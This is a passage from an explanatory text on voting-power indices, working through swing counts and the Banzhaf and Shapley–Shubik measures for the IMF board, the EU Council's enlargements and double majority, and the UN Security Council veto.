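The figure is low for the same reason as Victor's. The United States has a swing in every winning coalition, but with such a high quota, most other directors belong to most of those coalitions too. All the directors together therefore have about 15 times as many swings as the United States alone. If decisions required unanimity, each of the 25 directors would have 4% of the power regardless of their votes, and a quota of 85% moves power part of the way towards that equal split.

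Leech also solved the inverse problem of finding the voting weights that produce a chosen level of power. To raise the American index to 17.5%, in line with its voting weight at the time, the IMF would have had to give the United States 67.5% of the votes. If the same weights applied to decisions that need only 50% of the votes, the United States would become a dictator. De Raaij and colleagues repeated the calculation and found that the adaptive index removed most of this distortion.

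There is no equivalent of Leech's estimate for 2025. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues calculated a different index, which considers only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, and reported results for a 50% quota. On the Board of Governors, where each country casts its own votes, nine countries can reach that quota, and 111 of the 188 countries in the study have an index of zero. Those countries are not necessarily dummies, because a country that belongs to none of the smallest winning coalitions can still be critical in a larger one. For North Hempstead, a zero meant that its vote could never matter.

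## The Council of the European Union: how new members shift power among old ones

In the Council of the European Union, national ministers vote on EU laws. Like the New York county boards, the Council has members with very different populations, but its membership also changes. Whenever countries join, the governments have to decide how many votes to give them and where to set the quota. These decisions changed the balance of power among the old members even when the governments tried to preserve it.

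### Luxembourg's vote in 1958

The Council began in 1958 as the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, which had six members. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A *qualified majority* was 12 of the 17 votes, so the weighted voting game is [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

France has a swing when the other supporters of a proposal have between 8 and 11 votes, which happens in ten cases. In six of them, Germany and Italy both vote "yes" and the three smallest members add at most 3 votes. In the other four, only one of Germany and Italy votes "yes", Belgium and the Netherlands both vote "yes", and Luxembourg can vote either way. By the same reasoning, Germany and Italy also have ten swings each.

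Belgium has a swing when the others have 10 or 11 votes. This requires the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large members to vote yes. Luxembourg can again vote either way, so Belgium has six swings. The Netherlands also has six.

Luxembourg would have a swing only if the other members of a coalition had exactly 11 votes. The other five countries each have an even number of votes, so no combination of them adds up to 11, and Luxembourg has no swings. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy counts 42 swings in total, which gives each large member a Banzhaf index of 24%, Belgium and the Netherlands 14% each, and Luxembourg 0%.

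The weights seemed generous to Luxembourg, which had 5.9% of the votes and a far smaller share of the population. With the quota at 12, however, its vote could make a difference only when other rules applied, such as unanimity. It would have had six swings at a quota of 11, or four at a quota of 13.

### The paradox of new members

The United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The Community wanted Denmark and Ireland to have more votes than Luxembourg but fewer than Belgium. It therefore multiplied the old members' votes by 2.5, but only doubled Luxembourg's. The new quota was 41 of 58 votes, or 70.7%, almost the same percentage as before. When Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, the other members kept theirs and the quota rose to 45 of 63.

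The swings in this table follow from the Banzhaf measures that Felsenthal and Machover calculated for the three Councils. Each figure is for a single country.

| Member | 1958: votes | 1958: swings (of 32) | 1973: votes | 1973: swings (of 256) | 1981: votes | 1981: swings (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 | 10 | 10 | 53 | 10 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 10 | 53 | 10 | 100 |
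| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 6 | 5 | 29 | 5 | 52 |
| Greece | – | – | – | – | 5 | 52 |
| Denmark, Ireland | – | – | 3 | 21 | 3 | 26 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 26 |

Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4% in 1973 and to 3.2% in 1981, but its Banzhaf measure rose from 0 to 2.0% and then to 5.1%. Every other old member's measure fell both times.

In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) called this the *paradox of new members*. An old member can gain power when a voting body expands, even though the old members' votes and the decision rule stay the same. They found real instances in the Council and in the US Electoral College. The old members' votes did change in 1973, but the change reduced Luxembourg's relative weight. If the Community had given Luxembourg 2.5 votes, in proportion to the other old members, it would have had the same five swings.

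In 1973, Luxembourg had a swing when the other members voting "yes" had 39 or 40 votes in total. The four large members together had 40, which gave Luxembourg one swing. Any three of them also had 40 with Belgium and the Netherlands, which gave it four more. The United Kingdom was in four of these five coalitions, so its entry created new swings for Luxembourg. Denmark and Ireland were in none of them, because no coalition of the other members that included either country had 39 or 40 votes.

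In 1981, Luxembourg's vote was decisive when the other members voting "yes" had 43 or 44 votes between them. This happens in 26 cases, and in 16 of them Greece, the new member, votes "yes". For example, three large members together with Greece, Belgium and Denmark have 43 votes. The other ten cases involve only old members, whose 43 votes would have been enough under the old quota of 41 but now needed Luxembourg's two to reach 45.

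Denmark and Ireland lost power through the same change. Their third vote would have given them an advantage over Luxembourg only if some combination of the remaining members' votes added up to exactly 42, and none did. From 1981, the three countries therefore had equal power, although Luxembourg had one vote fewer.

In 1981 the governments kept the votes and the percentage quota constant to preserve the existing balance. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) quotes Brams and Affuso's later verdict that plausible but arbitrary weights can have effects that are "not only unanticipated but also bizarre". Felsenthal and Machover attribute Luxembourg's gains in 1973, 1981 and 1995 mostly to blunders in allocating the weights. Luxembourg lost most of its power in 1986, when Spain and Portugal joined and its measure fell back to 2.0%.

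The paradox could still be a quirk of the index. To test this, Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, replaced coin tosses with bargaining over a fixed budget. In her model, a country drawn by lottery proposes how to divide the budget, and the members vote on the proposal. If it fails, they draw a proposer again. Each country accepts any offer at least as good as what it expects to get if bargaining continues.

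| Expected share of the budget | 1958 | 1973 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.8% | 15.9% | 16.0% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.9% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | – | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Luxembourg | 4.8% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

Even as a dummy, Luxembourg can expect to receive something, because the lottery sometimes picks it to make the proposal. It gains in 1973, as it does under the Banzhaf measure, but loses in 1981. Greek entry instead benefits the four large members, Belgium and the Netherlands, which together had 50 of the 58 votes before Greece joined. These six could have approved the enlargement by qualified majority out of self-interest, although each gained only about a tenth of a percentage point. The paradox therefore does not depend on the assumption that members vote by coin toss, and Drouvelis and colleagues also observed it in the laboratory.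 But which members gain depends on what they are deciding.

The practical effect of these shifts is less clear. Under the Luxembourg Accords of 1966, a government could insist on unanimity when it believed a vital national interest was at stake. Koenig and Braeuninger (1998) link the later transition to majority voting with the Community's 1985 plan for 282 internal-market measures and the accession of Greece, Spain and Portugal. Before that transition, Luxembourg's swings under the formal rule were probably worth less than the veto that every member had.

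### The present double majority

The EU later replaced the weighted votes with a *double majority*, which took effect in November 2014. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, support it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. But a minority needs at least four states to block a proposal on the population criterion, so any 24 states can pass one whatever their population. Germany, France and Italy, for example, have 47% of the population but cannot block a proposal that all the others support.

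No set of weights can reproduce this rule. An exchange between two coalitions proves this, by the same reasoning as with Napel's three pairs. The first coalition consists of the 14 most populous states except Poland, plus Malta and Luxembourg. The second contains every state except Germany, Italy, Croatia, Malta and Luxembourg. Both can pass a proposal. The first then trades Malta and Luxembourg to the second for Poland.

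| Coalition | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the exchange | 15 | 83% | passes |
| Second, before the exchange | 22 | 67% | passes |
| First, after the exchange | 14 | 90% | fails |
| Second, after the exchange | 23 | 59% | fails |

The first coalition now has too few states, and the second has too little population. In a weighted voting game, the exchange would leave the two coalitions' combined weight unchanged, so at least one of them would still win.

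The Banzhaf index still works because it needs only a list of winning coalitions. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, describe the rule as a combination of three weighted games, in which a coalition must win either both the population game and the states game or a third game with a quota of 24 states. They omit the third game from their calculations because it makes almost no difference. An earlier study they cite found only 19 coalitions of 24 states with less than 65% of the population.

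Germany has 18.8% of the population and an index of 12.2%, while Malta has 0.1% of the population and an index of 1.7%. Small states benefit from the states criterion, which counts every country equally. Combining two criteria can also make the two main indices disagree about who is stronger, which never happens in a weighted voting game. If the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, which together have only 14% of the population, always voted as a group, the Banzhaf index would rank the group above Germany, but the Shapley–Shubik index would rank Germany first.

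### Enlargement to 33 or 36 members

Kovács and colleagues apply the present rule to two possible enlargements. In the first, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia join, giving the EU 33 members. In the second, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also join, giving it 36. The researchers compute both power indices from recent population figures, using a method that stores the winning coalitions compactly as a diagram of successive yes-or-no choices.

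The enlargement to 33 members produces the paradox again. The most populous states lose power, but the smallest gain slightly, even though there are six more members. Montenegro, which is about as populous as Malta, would have an index of 1.80%, compared with Malta's present 1.74%. The study's text gives Latvia a gain of 2 percentage points, but its tables imply only about 0.02.

Rounding contributes to this result. The population grows by only 3.9%, but the number of states needed rises from 15 to 19, because 55% of 33 is slightly more than 18. The actual requirement therefore rises from 55.6% of the states to 57.6%, which makes the states criterion, the one that favours small states, harder to meet. With 36 members, the requirement is 20 states, or 55.6% again, while the population is 14.5% larger than today, and all 27 present members have a smaller index.

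| Country | Banzhaf index with 27 members | Banzhaf index with 36 members |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| France | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Italy | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Spain | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Ukraine | – | 5.4% |
| Poland | 6.2% | 4.9% |

Germany, which now has the highest index, would lose the most percentage points, but Poland would lose 21% of its present index, compared with 17% for Germany. Ukraine would enter in fifth place, just ahead of Poland, and the nine newcomers would together have 18.6% of the power.

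These losses are in a member's share of power, which can change differently from its Banzhaf measure. In Felsenthal and Machover's figures for 1986, for example, Ireland's index rose from 4.1% to 4.6% while its measure fell slightly. For the Banzhaf approach, Kovács and colleagues report only the index, so their figures do not show how much less often an existing member would decide a vote.

They nevertheless doubt that many governments would support an EU of 36 under the present voting system. Every member state must consent to an accession, so any government that dislikes the new balance of power can block the accession or demand a different voting rule first. The index cannot show whether losing one or two percentage points of voting power would outweigh a government's interest in trade or security.

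### Penrose's square-root rule

One test of whether the governments chose fair weights is whether all EU citizens have equal influence. According to Penrose, this requires each country's power to be proportional to the square root of its population.

Suppose the citizens of each country vote on a proposal and their minister follows the majority. A citizen decides the outcome only if their vote decides the national result and their country's vote decides the result in the Council. Under Penrose's assumptions, the citizen's influence is the product of the probabilities of these two events, and the second probability is the country's Banzhaf measure.

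Napel derives the first probability for a country with n voters, where n is an odd number, 2k + 1. One voter is decisive if the other 2k are evenly divided. If they all toss fair coins, the probability of this is

(2k)! / (k! × k!) × 1/2²ᵏ ≈ √(2/(πn)).

The approximation is close when n is large. A voter is decisive about once in 1,250 votes in a country with 1 million voters, and about once in 11,300 in a country with 81 million. The larger country has 81 times as many voters, but each is decisive only nine times less often, so the country needs nine times the power in the Council to compensate. In general, a country's Banzhaf measure must be proportional to √n for voters in different countries to have equal power.

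Sweden proposed square-root weights during earlier treaty negotiations. The argument over voting in the Council reopened when the December 2003 summit failed to agree on a European constitution. *Population and Votes in the Council of Ministers* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) set out the mathematics behind that argument. Poland proposed square-root weights again in June 2007, at the summit on what became the Treaty of Lisbon, but the governments adopted the double majority instead.

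Applying Penrose's rule to the population figures in Kovács and colleagues' study makes it clear who would benefit from it today.

| Country | Share of population | Share of power under the square-root rule | Present Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| France | 15.2% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Spain | 10.7% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Romania | 4.3% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
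| Sweden | 2.4% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

By Penrose's standard, the double majority gives too much power to the largest states, through the population criterion, and to the smallest, through the states criterion. States in between, including Poland and Sweden, get too little. Poland also had another reason to object in 2007, because the rules then in force gave it 27 votes to Germany's 29, with less than half Germany's population. Square-root weights would have reduced this advantage, but by less than the double majority would have.

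A country's voting power depends on the quota as well as its weight, so weights proportional to the square root of population do not guarantee power in the same proportion. For an EU of 27 members, the Polish researchers Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that a quota of about 61.6% would make each country's power almost exactly proportional to its weight.

### The dispute over the coin toss

The square root comes entirely from the assumption that citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. If that were true, a referendum with a million voters would nearly always end within a tenth of a percentage point of a tie. Real votes are rarely that close, because people in the same country follow the same news, belong to the same parties and share many interests.

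The rule changes if we instead assume that every possible number of "yes" votes among the other 2k citizens, from none to all of them, is equally likely. An even split is then one of 2k + 1 possibilities, so its probability is 1/n. A voter in the country of 81 million is therefore 81 times less likely to be decisive than one in the country of 1 million, so power in the Council should be proportional to population.

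Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested this empirically in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). In the elections they studied, the frequency of close results depended much less on the size of the electorate than the coin-toss model predicts. Their data suggested weights proportional to the population to the power of 0.9, instead of 0.5. The country with 81 times the population would then need about 52 times the weight, not nine times.

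Felsenthal and Machover generally defend the index as a way to judge voting rules, not to forecast votes. A constitution should not give a country more or less power because of the opinions of its citizens or ministers, so its designers should disregard what they know about those opinions. Without that information, they have no reason to consider one division of the voters more likely than another. Over the long term, they could not know the voters' preferences anyway, since nobody can predict the issues and alliances of future decades.

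They give a similar answer to the objection that ministers usually negotiate until they reach a consensus, so the final vote is little more than a formality. They argue that the negotiations amount to a series of informal straw polls, and that all the participants know which coalitions could win a formal vote.

This defence is convincing for comparisons between members of the Council. Luxembourg had no swings in 1958 because of the voting rule, whatever its minister thought. The defence is weaker for the square-root rule, which is supposed to equalise the influence of actual citizens. People in one country tend to vote alike, and a constitution should not ignore that tendency as if it were a passing opinion. Designers who know nothing about how people will vote must also still choose a model. Treating all divisions of the voters as equally likely leads to the square-root rule, while treating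 all vote totals as equally likely leads to proportionality. De Raaij and colleagues' adaptive index, which changes the chance of a "yes" vote to match the quota, does not account for the tendency to vote alike, because its voters still decide independently.

### Power and the EU budget

If formal power brings material gains, countries with more of it should receive more EU money than their needs explain. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) looked for this effect in the members' shares of EU spending between 1976 and 2001. They compared how well those shares were explained by voting power and by the needs that the EU's declared policies are meant to meet, mainly through support for farming and for poorer members.

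They attributed at least 60% of the spending to power politics and the remaining 40% to the declared policies. When they used measures of power that allow for similar preferences and cooperation between countries, power politics accounted for as much as 90%.

The study measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which suits a budget because a budget is a prize to divide. The result therefore does not directly support the Banzhaf index. In *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz extended the data to 2012, used other statistical methods and measured power by the nucleolus. They found that power still mattered, but less than in the earlier work. The choice of measure makes a large difference here. For the Council of 1973, the nucleolus divides all the power among the four large members and gives the other five none.

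Greece's entry allows a more specific check, because most countries' votes stayed the same while their power changed. Drouvelis and colleagues point out that, in Kauppi and Widgrén's data, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom had larger budget shares after Greece joined. Yet all three had lost power on the Banzhaf measure, with Ireland falling from 8.2% to 5.1%. Power and money could still be linked, because farm policy and national needs were also changing, and governments bargain over things that never appear in the budget. The budget data are consistent with powerful members obtaining more money, but they cannot show how much a member gains from a change in its voting power alone.

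## The UN Security Council: what a veto is worth

The UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and send peacekeepers, has 15 members. Five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of them can block a resolution alone, whereas in the Council of the European Union the other governments can outvote any single member. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten Security Council members for two-year terms. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it.

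These five vetoes are deliberate, unlike the one that the town of Victor acquired in Ontario County. The major powers refused to found the UN without them. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, recounts how the American senator Tom Connally answered the smaller states that objected in 1945. He told them they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the UN Charter, then tore up his own copy of the draft.

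### Counting the swings

Napel represents the Council as the weighted voting game [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, ..., 1], in which each permanent member has seven votes and each of the ten elected members has one. These weights are not in the Charter, but they produce the same winning coalitions as its voting rules. The five permanent members have 35 votes together and need four elected members to reach 39. Four permanent members and all ten elected members have only 38, so any permanent member can block a proposal.

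A permanent member has a swing when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote "yes". The ten elected members can vote in 1,024 ways. In 176 of these, three or fewer vote "yes", so each permanent member has 848 swings. An elected member has a swing only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote "yes". There are 84 ways to choose those three, so each elected member has 84 swings.

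| | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 848 | 84 |
| Banzhaf measure | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| Banzhaf index | 16.7% | 1.65% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% |

The ten elected members have 840 swings between them, slightly fewer than France has alone.

Until 1965 the Council had 11 members, six of them elected, and a draft resolution needed seven votes, according to the UK Government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015). An elected member had 5 swings out of a possible 1,024, and a permanent member had 57. Adding four elected seats raised each elected member's Banzhaf index from 1.59% to 1.65%, another case of the paradox of new members. The increase is tiny because an elected member's vote can still change the outcome only when all five permanent members agree.

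The model's most important omission is abstention. The Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Working Methods*, 2024), but in practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a draft. If all five abstained, nine elected members could pass a resolution by themselves, which is impossible in the weighted game. Between 2016 and 2025, China abstained on several drafts that Russia alone vetoed, including drafts on Syria, Mali and Yemen. The weighted game cannot represent a government that dislikes a draft but is willing to let it pass, so it overstates how often the permanent members block drafts and understates how often the elected members' votes matter.

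The Charter also requires a member that is party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members have rarely done so since 1960. If they did, a permanent member would lose its veto in some of the cases where it most wants one.

### Why the two indices differ so much

A permanent member has about ten times the power of an elected member by the Banzhaf index, and 105 times by the Shapley–Shubik index. The two indices differed by only a few percentage points in the small games of the first section.

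The difference comes from how the Shapley–Shubik index weights swings. An elected member has a swing only when it joins exactly eight others, and each such swing counts for 8! × 6!/15!, or 1/45,045. Its 84 swings therefore add up to 0.19%. A permanent member can have a swing when it joins eight to 14 others, and the index gives far more weight to the largest of these coalitions.

| Elected members voting "yes" | Permanent member's swings | Share of its Banzhaf count | Share of its Shapley–Shubik index |
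|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 29.7% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 210 | 24.8% | 7.1% |
| 7 | 120 | 14.2% | 11.2% |
| 8 | 45 | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.2% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.0% |

A third of a permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index comes from the single case in which the 14 other members all vote "yes". The index is based on the orders in which members can join a coalition. The last of the five permanent members usually joins late, after more than enough elected members, and is therefore pivotal. An elected member is pivotal only if all five permanent members join early.

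Napel describes another way to reach the same figures, in which every member votes "yes" with the same probability, but that probability varies from draft to draft and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Drafts therefore range from widely popular to widely unpopular. The Shapley–Shubik index is a member's chance of being critical under this assumption, while the Banzhaf measure is that chance when members vote by independent coin tosses. About 16% of drafts would pass under Napel's assumption, compared with 2.6% under coin tosses.

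Neither assumption fits the Council well. If members voted by coin toss, near-unanimity would be very rare, but sponsors usually look for wide support before they call a vote. Assuming a common probability of voting "yes" leaves out the rivalry between the United States and Russia, which causes many vetoes. Still, the comparison shows that an elected member's influence depends heavily on how much the members tend to agree.

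### The axioms behind the indices

Instead of choosing a model of how members vote, one can list properties that a measure of power ought to have and find out which measures have them all. Mathematicians call such properties axioms. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index have three in common:

- *Anonymity*: a member's power depends on its position under the rule and not on its name. If France and China exchanged positions, they would exchange power.
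- *The dummy axiom*: a member who has no swings has no power.
- *Transfer*: this axiom concerns two rules for the same members, and two further rules made by combining them. One of these passes a proposal only if both original rules would pass it, and the other passes it if at least one of them would. A member's power under the two original rules must add up to the same total as its power under the two combined ones.

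The Council's rule is a combination of this kind. It requires "yes" votes from all five permanent members and from at least nine members in total.

| Condition for passing a draft | Permanent member's swings | Elected member's swings |
|---|---|---|
| All five permanent members | 1,024 | 0 |
| Any nine members | 3,003 | 3,003 |
| Both (the Council's rule) | 848 | 84 |
| At least one of the two | 3,179 | 2,919 |

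The first two rows add up to 4,027 swings for a permanent member and 3,003 for an elected member. The last two rows add up to the same totals.

The two measures differ in a fourth axiom, which sets the total of all members' power. For the Shapley–Shubik index the total is always 1. For the Banzhaf measure it is the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which for the Council is 5,080/16,384, or 31%. The game theorist Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the three common axioms and has a total of 1. In 1979 he and Lloyd Shapley proved the corresponding result for the Banzhaf measure and its total.

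The proofs start from a rule under which a proposal needs the consent of every member of one group and of nobody else. Members outside the group are dummies and have no power. Members inside it have equal power by anonymity, so each one's power is the total divided by the size of the group. If the group consists of the five permanent members and four particular elected ones, each of the nine has 1/9 under the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/256 under the Banzhaf measure. Under the Council's actual rule, any of 210 such groups can pass a draft, and the transfer axiom extends the result from single groups to the whole rule.

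The axioms characterise the Banzhaf measure but not the Banzhaf index, because dividing by all voters' swings combined breaks the transfer property. Whether the axioms justify the measure is also disputed. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) object that nobody has given a good reason for transfer, and that the axioms about total power are either unnecessary or ad hoc. The objection about total power seems right for the Banzhaf measure, since nobody would propose that total without already intending to count swings.

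This does not trouble Felsenthal and Machover, who think the Banzhaf measure needs no axioms because it is the probability of deciding a vote. They consider the axioms essential only to the Shapley–Shubik index, whose random orders they regard as convenient but not a serious account of how coalitions form. Scores that add up to 1 make sense when power means a share of a prize, but a Security Council resolution seldom gives its supporters a prize to divide.

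### Preventing action and initiating it

A Banzhaf measure of 5.2% seems low for a government whose veto nobody can overrule. Coleman's separate measures of blocking and passing explain the low figure. The 15 members can vote in 32,768 ways, of which 848 pass a draft and 31,920 do not. Coleman's blocking measure divides a member's swings by 848, and his passing measure divides them by 31,920.

| | Permanent member | Elected member |
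|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 848/848 = 1 | 84/848 = 0.10 |
| Power to initiate action | 848/31,920 = 0.027 | 84/31,920 = 0.003 |

The power to prevent equals 1 for veto players and for nobody else. The power to initiate is low even for them, because a veto does little to help a government get anything done. The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller number, so it is also low.

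Two votes on Western Sahara in October 2026 show that a veto lets a member block a resolution but doesn't help it pass one. The United States proposed a resolution that supported Moroccan sovereignty over the territory and would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. It received 11 votes (The Rio Times, *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, 2026), but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed to extend the mission for a year. Only three members voted for this draft, one voted against and 11 abstained (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026), so it failed without a veto. The mission's mandate expired the next day.

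The value of a veto also depends on how many other members have one. The next table keeps the nine-vote requirement and changes only who has a veto.

| Who has a veto | France's Banzhaf measure | France's power to initiate | Share of divisions that pass a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% | 0.13 | 30.4% |
| Only France | 39.5% | 0.25 | 19.8% |
| The other four permanent members | 1.3% | 0.007 | 4.5% |
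| All five permanent members | 5.2% | 0.027 | 2.6% |

If the other four permanent members keep their vetoes, France's own veto raises its swings from 210 to 848. In the 210 cases, France supplies the ninth vote that a draft needs. In the other 638, the draft has nine votes without France and fails only if France vetoes it. But the other four vetoes take away far more of France's swings than its own veto adds, because they block so many drafts regardless of how France votes.

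The first row shows the rule the Council uses for procedural questions, which need nine votes and cannot be vetoed. In February 2022 the Council used this rule to refer the situation in Ukraine to the General Assembly after Russia had vetoed a resolution. On procedural questions France's Banzhaf measure is more than three times as high as on substantive ones, although its index falls from 16.7% to 6.7%, the same as every other member's. Governments that defend the veto evidently care more about being able to block decisions than about how often their vote decides the outcome.

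### How should a measure treat veto players?

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) argues that the Banzhaf measure mismeasures the power of veto players, which it calls blockers. It proposes five postulates, or conditions that any reasonable measure should meet.

Two of the postulates concern blocs, groups of members who merge and vote as one. A bloc that includes a veto player should have no more power than its members had in total before merging. The reasoning is that the draft fails whenever the veto player votes "no", so the partners add nothing. The strong version covers every bloc with at least one veto player, and the weak version covers only blocs made up entirely of veto players. The Banzhaf measure violates both. If France, the United Kingdom and the United States merged, their combined measure would rise from 15.5% to 20.7%.

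Two more postulates set a minimum for a veto player's power. The members of a winning coalition can act together like a dictator, and a veto player is at least as important as any other member. The stronger postulate therefore requires a veto player in a winning coalition of s members to have at least 1/s of a dictator's power. The smallest winning coalition in the Security Council has nine members, so a permanent member should have at least 11.1%, but its Banzhaf measure is 5.2%. The weaker postulate requires this minimum only when every member of the winning coalition is a veto player. The Banzhaf measure violates it too, because when a decision needs the agreement of all three members of a group, each has 1/4 instead of at least 1/3.

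The last postulate is that adding a veto player to an existing body should not change the other members' relative power to get proposals passed. The Banzhaf measure satisfies this postulate, but the Shapley–Shubik index does not. In [8; 6, 3, 2], A has three times B's power by the Banzhaf measure and four times by the Shapley–Shubik index. If every proposal also needs a president's consent, the Banzhaf ratio stays at three, but the Shapley–Shubik ratio rises to five. The Shapley–Shubik index also fails the strong postulate about blocs, but meets the other three.

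Abizadeh and Vetta's own *recursive measure* meets all five. It gives members credit for results to which they contributed without being critical. In each possible division of the votes, a member's score is:

- 1 if the member is critical
- 0 if the member is on the losing side
- otherwise, the average of the member's scores in all the divisions that have the same result but one vote fewer on the winning side.

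The measure is the average of these scores over all 2ⁿ divisions. Suppose that three members with one vote each pass a proposal unanimously under majority rule. None is critical. Removing one "yes" vote gives three possible divisions of two against one. Each member is critical in two of them, so each scores 2/3.

On the Security Council, this method gives each permanent member about 21.8% and each elected member about 1.9%. The permanent members gain the most because they often block a draft together. In September 2026, for example, Russia and China both voted against extending a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports 11 votes for, two against and two abstentions. Either veto alone would have blocked the extension, so neither was critical. The Banzhaf measure therefore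 counts no swing for either government, while the recursive measure gives each a score of 1/2.

Defenders of the Banzhaf measure have good answers to most of these objections. Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding members' measures at all, since these are probabilities of events that can happen together. Whenever a draft passes, all five permanent members are critical, so the sum counts that division five times. It is also reasonable that three veto players gain by merging, because a draft then needs one consent from them instead of three, and they no longer block one another.

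Another objection to the minimum of 1/s is that it treats a dictator's power as a quantity that the coalition's members divide among themselves. Abizadeh and Vetta reject an older postulate about veto players' shares for a similar reason. They argue that it concerns the value of a vote to a buyer rather than the power to affect a result.

The double veto is the harder case. Persuading Russia alone would not have saved the Iran panel, and the Banzhaf measure reflects this correctly. But it would be odd to conclude that neither government had exercised any power. The recursive measure is the better guide to who brought about a result, although the Banzhaf measure is better for judging how much a change in one vote would achieve.

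### How the permanent members use their vetoes

The five permanent members have the same power under the rule, but they use it very differently. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a count kept by a reference site on the Council's procedure, lists 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. These vetoes blocked 265 proposals.

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
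| Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union) | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

Russia and China each cast another veto in September, over Iran, and Russia cast one more in October, over Western Sahara. According to the UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, France and Britain last cast vetoes on 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a resolution on the US invasion of Panama.

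Vetoes have become more common again. Security Council Report counts ten vetoed drafts in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade, and seven in 2024, the most in a year since 1986. All 15 vetoes that China cast between 2007 and 2025 were joint vetoes with Russia, so Russia's veto alone would have blocked each draft. China must have had some other reason for casting them, such as showing support for Russia or stating its own position.

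These counts leave out what diplomats call the *pocket veto*. Members often drop or rewrite a draft because a permanent member threatens to vote against it. Such threats rarely leave a written record, since members usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. The list therefore doesn't show how much France and the United Kingdom have prevented since 1989. The Banzhaf index also leaves out this kind of influence, because it assumes that proposals come from outside and that members only vote on them, while a veto player on the real Council also influences what the proposals contain. Russia has defended the veto for this reason, arguing that it should push members towards compromise.

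Other governments have tried to discourage vetoes. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each one, normally within ten working days, as it did on 1 October 2026 after the vetoes over Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Governments that cast a veto don't have to explain it there, but up to the end of 2025 all of them chose to speak. Abolishing the veto is much less likely, because all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment to the Charter.

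### Aid to elected members

Elected members can't block anything alone, and their Banzhaf measure is only 0.5%. Their votes nevertheless seem to be worth money. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, compares the foreign aid that countries received before, during and after their terms. A country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it served, and its aid from the UN rose by 8%. The increase began around a country's election and ended when it left the Council. The increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events, when votes should matter most.

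The countries' needs do not follow a two-year Council term, so it is hard to attribute the extra money to them. The timing is weaker evidence that the money changed any votes. A donor might also want an elected member's goodwill in negotiations, or a larger majority for a resolution that would pass anyway.

The payments make more sense in light of Coleman's measures. The United States can block a resolution alone but needs at least eight other votes to pass one. The 0.5% figure includes all the cases in which a permanent member votes "no" and the elected members' votes make no difference. Once all five permanent members support a draft, an elected member is critical in 84 of the 512 ways the other nine can divide, or 16%. If two permanent members abstain, the draft needs six elected members instead of four, and the figure rises to 25%. A government that already has the permanent members'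 consent therefore has good reason to seek the elected members' votes.

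## A committee of nine: when forming a bloc pays its members and costs the rest

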